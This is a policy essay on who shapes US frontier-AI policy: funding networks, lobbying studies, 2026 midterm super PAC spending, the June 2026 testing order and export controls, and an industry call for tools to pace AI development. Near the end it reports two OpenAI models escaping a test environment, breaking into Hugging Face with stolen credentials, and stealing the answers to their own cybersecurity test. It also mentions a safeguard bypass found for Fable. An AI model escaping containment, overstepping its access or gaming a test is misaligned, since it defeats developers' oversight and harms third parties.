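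Think tanks write analysis for officials and employ many of the people governments later appoint. Funded fellowships place experts directly inside legislative offices and agencies, including offices that couldn't otherwise afford an AI specialist. Even if the funder never tells fellows what to say, it affects what kind of specialist advises the office.

Private access leaves little public record, so the public mostly learns of it through leaks. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but Axios reported that he was Amazon's point of contact when the company raised safety concerns about Anthropic. Sacks could call Trump directly, as he did about a testing order in 2026.

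Lobbying is a more organised attempt to do the same thing. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who has proposed a single federal rulebook for AI, said that big technology companies contact her "every single day" to object to the proposal (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*). Lobbyists can also pressure legislators through voters. For example, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety testing.

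Campaign money can help elect politicians who already agree with the donor, or give other politicians a reason to listen. Much of it now goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations buy access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members who had donated to campaigns, but told only some offices, chosen at random, that they were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

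### The networks around Biden and Trump

The network around Biden's staff drew much of its money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that works partly on global catastrophic risks. Transformer reports that the foundation funded RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency.

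Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who did key work on the 2022 chip controls, had all worked at CSET. Matheny, its founding director, left the White House in 2022 to run RAND. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project also belonged to what Transformer calls a "cluster" of leaders, investors and foundations around the administration.

Trump's network includes technology investors and former technology executives. Krishnan was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was a managing director at the AI company Scale AI. Sacks was an executive at PayPal, which Peter Thiel co-founded, and has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Vice President JD Vance worked at Thiel's investment firm Mithril, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his 2022 Senate campaign.

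Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Sam Altman and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. According to Mitchell, Marc Andreessen, a former Democrat, donated millions to Trump's 2024 campaign after Biden tried to regulate large technology companies.

These jobs, grants and donations are documented, but their effect on policy is mostly inferred. Transformer writes only that each group "appears" to have shaped the administration's priorities. Transformer has an interest of its own, because Coefficient Giving is its primary funder and also funds the centre where the article's author works. The article still criticises both the race story that Biden's advisers accepted and the version that Trump's advisers tell.

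The best evidence of advisers' influence is their role in writing policy. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting Biden's executive order on AI, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. On the other side, Trump's order of January 2025 assigned a group of advisers that included Sacks and Kratsios to write the AI Action Plan. People from both networks therefore helped decide what a policy said, rather than only having contact with those who did.

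It is still hard to say how different these policies would have been with other advisers. Presidents tend to appoint people who share their views, so Trump may have chosen investors who dislike regulation because he disliked it too. Biden's officials may have recruited from CSET because few other places employed people who understood both chips and China. In either case, the advisers would have worked out the details of a policy whose direction the president had already chosen.

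The Brennan Center (2025) writes that much of Trump's Action Plan "echoes talking points pushed by AI industry lobbyists". The resemblance alone does not establish whether the lobbyists persuaded the White House or whether former investors working there held the same beliefs as current investors.

The two networks had different incentives. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so it stands to profit from looser rules. Open Philanthropy made grants without expecting a profit, but it also had commercial ties to AI companies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Critics of Open Philanthropy could fairly ask whether rules that large, safety-minded companies can meet would hurt their smaller competitors.

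Neither network fully controlled the president it advised. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told Mitchell that the White House technology office was "basically captive" to the industry, but he leads a rival populist faction and so has a reason to say this. Mitchell describes that faction as one of several groups competing for Trump's attention, along with social conservatives worried about children and security hawks worried about chip sales. Blackburn said that Trump had asked her to introduce her bill, even though the industry was lobbying against it. The moratorium on state AI laws failed even though Sacks and Kratsios supported it.

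### Whose preferences become policy

If elites usually get their way in American politics, they probably will on AI too. The best-known evidence that they do is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which major interest groups were on each side and whether the change happened within four years.

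Gilens and Page estimated how much the chance of a policy change rose as a group's support went from lowest to highest. An estimate of 1 would mean that the chance rose from 0% to 100%. The estimate for middle-income people was 0.64 when they were considered alone, but it fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a model that also included affluent people and interest groups. In that model, the estimate was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. The government made about 45% of the changes that four-fifths of affluent people supported, compared with about 18% of those that one-fifth supported.

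The drop from 0.64 to 0.03 is possible because middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things. Policy matches the preferences of the middle quite often, but Gilens and Page attribute this to the middle's agreement with the affluent. The result therefore depends heavily on the questions where the two groups differ. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of both groups agreed about 90% of the time. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%.

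That count treats 55% support the same as 85% support, so it could miss ways in which affluent people have more influence. But the study is poor evidence that the middle class has no influence, though people often describe it that way. Even the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

"Testing Theories of American Politics", by Gilens and Page, mainly covers a different kind of elite from the one that matters for AI. A household at the 90th income percentile earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so it was far less wealthy than Andreessen or Moskovitz. The paper's result for interest groups is more relevant, since it suggests that organised pressure affects policy independently of what the public wants. However, the paper counted the groups on each side, and wealthy, organised groups are now on both sides of the AI debate.

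In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) asked whether members of Congress adopt the public's way of talking about AI. He collected about five million Twitter messages about AI from the public, and messages about AI from members of the 115th and 116th Congresses (2017 to 2021). He used text analysis to sort the messages by whether they emphasised economics, geopolitics or ethics, then tested whether changes in the public's messages helped predict what members of Congress posted later.

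Members of Congress paid more attention to AI after the public did. But Schiff found that the public influenced them only when it talked about AI's economic side. When people discussed AI's ethical implications, they had no special influence on how much attention members gave to ethics. A legislator may therefore notice that voters are talking about AI and still describe the issue in terms that came from elsewhere, such as a company or think tank.

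This evidence is only suggestive, because a news story could prompt the public to post first and Congress to post a day later without either influencing the other. People who tweeted about AI before ChatGPT were also an unusual part of the public. The study covers what politicians talked about, so a member of Congress could ignore the public's ethical worries on Twitter and still vote for a rule that addressed them.

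### Experiments on lobbying

Experiments can separate influence from prior agreement because researchers randomly choose which legislators are lobbied. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports an experiment in which a staffer for a state legislature's veterans' caucus briefed legislators one-to-one on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were about 60% more likely to support the bills they were briefed on, a rise of about 5 percentage points. One briefing criticised a badly drafted bill, and legislators who received it became less likely to co-sponsor or vote for the bill.

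*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) then tested whether lobbyists could do the same. In the first experiment, the same staffer briefed some legislators, while a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, gave the same information to others. The staffer raised support by about 4 points, but the advocate had no detectable effect. In three further experiments in another state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research on student aid and building grants, with no detectable effect on whether the legislators tweeted their support.

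The table adds two experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise, by Yan (2020) and by Grose and colleagues (2022).

| Study | Who did the lobbying | Method | Effect on legislators' support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | A legislative staffer | Briefings in person | About 5 points higher |
| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | The same staffer | Briefings in person | About 4 points higher |
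| Camp and colleagues, first experiment | A citizen advocate | Briefings in person | No detectable effect |
| Camp and colleagues, three later experiments | Lobbyists for colleges | Research by email, and once also by post | No detectable effect |
| Yan | An interest group's staffer | Phone calls | No detectable effect |
| Grose and colleagues | A lobbyist | Meetings with legislators' staff | 12 points higher, but the lobbying worked only over dinner |

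Together these results suggest that the source of information matters a great deal. Legislators seem to have trusted a nonpartisan colleague more than an outsider who wanted something from them. If that also holds for AI, a fellow who works inside a congressional office may be more persuasive than a company lobbyist with the same facts. But the fellow could lose that advantage if the office came to think they spoke for a funder. The result is also a reason to be cautious about ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers, since ControlAI is an outside group too.

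The experiments probably understate what lobbyists can do. Camp and colleagues left legislative leaders out of two of the later ones, in one case because the lobbyist insisted on contacting all of them, so the results omit the people the lobbyist most wanted to reach. The bills were also already written, and a lobbyist might have more success getting a clause removed from an early draft. Very few legislators tweeted about the college programmes, with or without the research, which made a small effect hard to detect.

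None of the experiments involved an issue like AI, where companies have billions of dollars at stake and many legislators feel they don't understand the technology. Less informed legislators might be easier to persuade. Schiff and Schiff did randomise emails about AI to state legislators, but measured only whether offices engaged with the material. Zelizer also found that briefings persuaded only legislators who were already inclined to support a bill, so more information could push legislators further apart on AI.

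### What AI groups spent on the 2026 midterms

AI groups spent very little on US elections before 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that their super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in that year's midterms. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a lower figure of $72.3 million, taken from a tracker that Transformer runs. Groups that want stricter rules or oppose the industry's power spent $44.4 million of this, compared with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation.

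The largest group on the deregulatory side was Leading the Future, which wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group supports Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another.

Public First, its main rival, has the same structure but wants stronger safeguards. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a linked nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Gage puts Anthropic's total giving at $40 million. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but its staff gave directly to the super PACs. Anthropic executives and employees gave much of the $3.4 million that one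 of them raised in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Dario Amodei gave $1 million.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, by Sledge's count. Of this, $21.3 million went to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier model safety and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent most of the rest in his favour. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told OpenAI and Anthropic, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune (2026).

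Both networks did well in the other primaries. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores.

The networks then became much more cautious. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI was becoming. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

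The results on 3 November were poor for Leading the Future and mixed for Public First.

| Group | What it wants | Results in notable general election races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national standard | Its candidates lost a Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina, and won a House race in Florida |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards on AI | Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. Its Republicans lost two House races in Texas and one each in Alabama and Florida, but won a Senate race in Nebraska |
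| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Less political power for the AI industry | All the candidates they opposed lost |

The most expensive of these defeats was in South Carolina. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the estimate, to support the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, also supported losing Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

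The perfect record of the two groups in the last row is slightly less impressive than it sounds. Gage reports it as "11 for 11", but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they had ten different targets. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

### Why winning elections doesn't prove influence

A group can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed how much this affected the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future's long list of primary winners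 needs the same check before it is treated as evidence of power.

Party explains the general election results at least as well as AI money does. The pro-safety group Public First had the same goal in every race, but the Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost. In Florida's 25th district, it spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while the deregulatory group Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won in a year that favored Democrats.

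The advertising makes it even harder to treat the election results as a verdict on AI policy. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". In the Illinois primaries, Fortune (2026) found that advertising by AI and cryptocurrency groups only occasionally alluded to their industries. Voters persuaded by such adverts were not endorsing light regulation or strict safety testing.

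Voters cared about AI to some extent. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But data centres raise questions about electricity bills and land as well as AI, and people often tell pollsters that an issue matters when it would not change their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not decide most votes outside some local contests. Hashim edits Transformer, so Coefficient Giving's funding is relevant here too.

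Even when a group's money elects someone, it may change little about AI policy. Donors look for candidates who agree with them, so a new member who votes as a donor hoped may only be acting on earlier beliefs. If the money decided the race, the donor still influenced who sits in Congress, but the vote does not show that money changes legislators' minds. A donor who supports a candidate who is almost certain to win may affect neither the election's outcome nor the candidate's views.

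A group can also lose elections and still influence policy. The $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores could frighten other state legislators considering an AI law, even though the man who beat him also supports AI safety. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Innovation Council Action, a group backed by Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back or oppose. If a legislator drops a bill to protect their score, the group has changed policy without spending anything on that race, and this won't appear in campaign finance records.

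That kind of influence depends on fear, which the midterms may have reduced. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry groups after the groups' defeats, and thinks a strong law on frontier AI has become much more likely. But Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles, and it has money left for 2028. Votes in the Congress that sits from January 2027 will be better evidence of the groups' influence than the election results, especially the votes of members who supported strict AI rules before the spending began.

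## The US testing order of May and June 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration still rejected any approval process for frontier models. By July it was deciding when two companies could release their models to the public. Reporters have reconstructed who spoke to the president between those dates, sometimes to the exact day, so the episode is a better test of elite influence than election spending is. But many of their sources were anonymous, and some had taken sides in the dispute.

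### The Mythos briefings

Anthropic's Mythos model is unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic announced the model in April but did not release it to the public because hackers could have used it against critical infrastructure. Only the US government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions got access, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

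White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had already received confidential briefings in late February and March on what Mythos could do and what AI labs were developing internally. Startmag's *How and Why the White House Is Divided on AI* summarises the Politico article that reported these briefings. Politico relied mainly on two anonymous White House officials and another source close to the administration.

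Wiles did not usually work on AI policy, but Axios reports that she was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently declared the company a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. By early May the White House was writing guidance to let agencies get around that designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

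Bessent said publicly that "our charge in the U.S. government is maintaining safety", The Daily Signal reported. He went further in private, according to anonymous officials who spoke to Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) for *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*. The officials said he had complained that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was too slow to protect banks and critical infrastructure.

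It is safer to conclude that the briefings helped win two powerful sponsors, Wiles and Bessent, for an idea that already had some support than that they turned opponents of AI rules into supporters. The administration had opposed such rules, but nobody recorded what Wiles or Bessent thought about them before the briefings. A first draft of a cybersecurity order was also circulating in February, so some staff wanted action before most of the briefings took place. Vance heard the same warnings, yet opponents of the order later found allies among his staff, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

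Wiles and Bessent were briefed on an existing model and a kind of attack that banks already feared. This gave the briefings an advantage over the ones in which ControlAI warned British lawmakers about systems that nobody had built.

### Three camps in the White House

Politico's sources described three camps. One, led by David Sacks, wanted as little regulation as possible. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in March but still had influence with the president. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael wanted tighter barriers around models like Mythos, so that China could not use them for spying or sabotage. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a "first look" at new models. TechCentral.ie (2026) and The Daily Beast describe the same camps, but both were repeating Politico, so they don't independently confirm its account.

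The camps were probably less clearly divided than this. Just Security reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug". Wiles responded on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", although Politico's sources described her as more hardline than she appeared in public. Hassett then denied that anyone wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). His deputy, Ryan Baasch, later worked with Sacks to keep licensing out of the order.

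Nobody in these camps seems to have dismissed the danger. Sacks himself told Fox Business that "we need to take steps now to harden our systems." He and Hegseth both feared China but drew opposite conclusions. Checks on American releases look harmful if the main worry is that China will build better models, but useful if the worry is that China will get hold of American ones.

### The cancelled signing

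From late April, Cairncross's office discussed the order with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, whose executives had to sign confidentiality agreements. According to CNN reporting cited in Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, an earlier version would have required companies to share their models before launch, but officials had since made this voluntary. On 20 May executives read a paper copy of the text in a government building beside the White House, and everyone appeared to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated support. Sacks had also attended briefings that week and reportedly said he wouldn't stand in the way.

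Sacks then changed his mind and called Trump to object on the morning of 21 May, hours before the ceremony. According to Politico, he feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump called off the signing while some of the invited executives were still travelling. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead."

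The evidence that Sacks influenced Trump is much stronger than the evidence that anyone else did. The Washington Post reported that calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg convinced Trump not to sign. Musk replied that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Both had reason to play down their influence, and officials who had lost the argument had reason to blame billionaires. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) puts all three conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which doesn't settle whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before or after he decided.

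Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation." But he had let his staff arrange a signing ceremony, and he signed a similar order 12 days later, so the call from Sacks explains why he stopped that morning better than a general dislike of regulation does.

The argument about China was also weaker than it sounded. Sacks has put the American lead at six to nine months, so holding a model back for the full 90 days in the draft would have used up a third to a half of it. But the review might have caused almost no delay if the government had examined a model while its developer was still testing it, and companies could have declined to take part.

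### From 90 days to 30

After the cancellation, officials considered dropping the early look at models and keeping only the cyber defence measures. Trump instead signed an order on 2 June that kept most of the draft. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the final text, while the details of the draft come from press reports of a leaked copy.

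| | Draft of 21 May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days before public release | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |

The 90 days were counted back from public release, but the 30 days are counted back from release to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If those partners had a model for a month before the public did, the government could see it up to 60 days before public release. The government therefore lost less time than the change from 90 to 30 suggests.

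Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government early access and work with it to choose the trusted partners.

The order's scope closely matches what had alarmed Bessent. It tests for hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help make a biological weapon would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety under Biden, which included aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. The report also warns that the testing could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short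 to find the risks.

An anonymous source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) also reports that he and Baasch pushed for the clause on licensing. But the draft was already voluntary and included such a clause, so Sacks was mostly defending existing text on those points. The shorter window was a change, but he may not have been solely responsible for it, since technology companies had asked for only 14 days, according to reporting by The Information that AFP cites.

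People who followed the order closely disagreed about who had won. A comment in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a discussion on LessWrong, called it a "fairly major win" for the officials worried about safety, because little had changed from the draft except the number of days. By contrast, the title of *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, includes the phrase "Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost." The order was weak compared with the mandatory testing that some officials wanted, but most of the draft became policy within two weeks of Sacks persuading the president to abandon it.

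### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing under the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models. In a letter, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off access to Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

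The Commerce Department used a procedure that lets it impose an export licence requirement on a single company without notice or public consultation. It had used the procedure before to block sales of advanced chips to China. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) writes in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

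It is doubtful that the law allows this. People who use Fable online receive its answers but never the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also covered foreigners from every country, although the regulation it cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Commerce could argue that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions.

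The two sides gave incompatible accounts of the danger. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and which people could also find with other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The technical evidence needed to judge between these accounts is not public.

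Sacks was now defending a much stricter measure than the one he had helped to stop. He had warned in May that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory, but in June he described a compulsory shutdown as a reluctant last resort. He may have seen responding to a flaw in a released model as different from routine checks before release, but he evidently did not oppose every government restriction on AI companies.

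Days before the letter, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The letter gave the government that power without the protection. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare).

### Licensing in practice

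OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 openly in late June. At the government's request, it instead launched the model on 26 June for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company made clear that it did not want such vetting to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

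Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a longer article for his employer, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so Conner considers the system voluntary in name only.

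He wants Congress to replace this system with a proper law, so he has a reason to stress the system's faults. But people with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says its author called the order a licensing regime in disguise as soon as Trump signed it.

The clause against licensing, which Sacks had fought for, did not prevent any of this because it limited only the new scheme. Under the clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, and another part of the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Conner sees the June controls as a stark contradiction of the order. They did contradict its spirit, but the text did not forbid Commerce from using export law.

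A normal licensing system also has published standards and usually some way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for early access in early August but kept it secret, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June controls "the worst version" of licensing because they were arbitrary and came after release. To comply, a developer needs to know the standard before it launches a model.

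The episode gives the debate about China its first rough measure of how long government control delays a frontier model. GPT-5.6 waited about 12 days for clearance, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Those delays are short compared with a US lead over China of six to nine months. But they don't include the effects of uncertainty, and a company might spend longer preparing its next model if it feared another shutdown.

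### Other explanations

Rivalry between agencies helps explain who got which role in the order and why it took so long, but not why the White House suddenly thought testing was worth doing. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of models, but the intelligence agencies wanted that job. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes this as a "knife fight" that stalled policy for weeks. Under the signed order, the NSA decides which models are covered and the Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, while Commerce has only a consulting role in the testing scheme. CSIS suggests that the Treasury's role partly reflects Bessent's own work on the threat.

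The feud with Anthropic better explains the June controls. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Even in May, the White House had blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but paid less attention when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5. Kahn reports that tests by both OpenAI and the British government found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos.

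The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that this was not only a feud. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took them as an answer to whether Anthropic was being singled out. They answer that only partly, because the government made a request to OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order. Officials may have restricted both companies' models because of the danger and treated Anthropic more harshly because of the feud. The feud doesn't explain the order of 2 June well, since Anthropic supported the draft and the order applied to every developer.

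Public pressure may have helped too. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists asked the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules, 79% wanted the government to test models for safety first. But this pressure was not enough to outweigh Sacks's objections at the time.

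Mythos best explains why the administration changed course in 2026 and not a year earlier. Without a model that could threaten banks, Bessent would have had little to be alarmed about. But Sacks, Hegseth and Bessent each wanted a different policy in response to the same model, so the government's response depended on which of them the president listened to, and when.

Sacks's call probably delayed the order by 12 days and may have reduced the government's time with each new model. It did much less to keep policy loose, because Commerce based its letter to Anthropic on export law and could have sent the same letter if Trump had signed the original draft on 21 May.

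## The call for a slowdown and the US response, July to November 2026

In the summer of 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked for oversight of their most powerful models. More than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing AI down. By the end of November six companies had signed a voluntary accord and President Trump had set up a task force, but Congress had passed no law on frontier models.

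### Three proposals for a regulator

Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating frontier models in the five weeks to mid-July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* found that all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and wanted the United States to set the terms instead of leaving them to a patchwork of states or rival countries. But each based his plan on a different existing regulator.

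| | Existing model | What he proposed | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | It could block a release from its first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US stockbrokers | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | Reviews would start as voluntary and could later become a condition of selling a model |
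| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum that certifies countries and companies | It would use access to frontier models and markets to make members comply |

These proposals differ considerably in strictness. Amodei was asking for licensing, and Hassabis for voluntary testing that might turn into licensing. Altman's position is harder to place, because OpenAI had published its own blueprint in June. OpenAI wanted the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models whether or not their developers agreed, but without the power to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, so a company could still release a model that did badly. An official who wanted to act on the new consensus would still have had to decide whether anyone could stop a release, which matters most to people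 worried about the race with China.

The three men agreed more fully on a narrower rule, which would cost AI developers almost nothing. In June they all signed a letter urging Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders.

On 27 July, Amodei also called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and distillation techniques that help China build powerful models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. Distillation means training one model on another's answers.

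### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first and more than 1,200 by the next day. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

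The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, perhaps faster than people can understand or control the results. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to pause rather than an actual pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

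This request was modest, because a government could develop the tools without giving up any of its lead. They would presumably include ways to inspect data centres and detect secret training runs.

The letter came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. The models then used stolen credentials and other exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself. The incident gave officials who worried about loss of control a real case of AI systems acting against their developer's intentions, where before they had relied mostly on forecasts.

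Altman took the idea to the White House. Axios reports that he talked with officials about building the tools and wanted the government, rather than any one company, to decide whether to use them.

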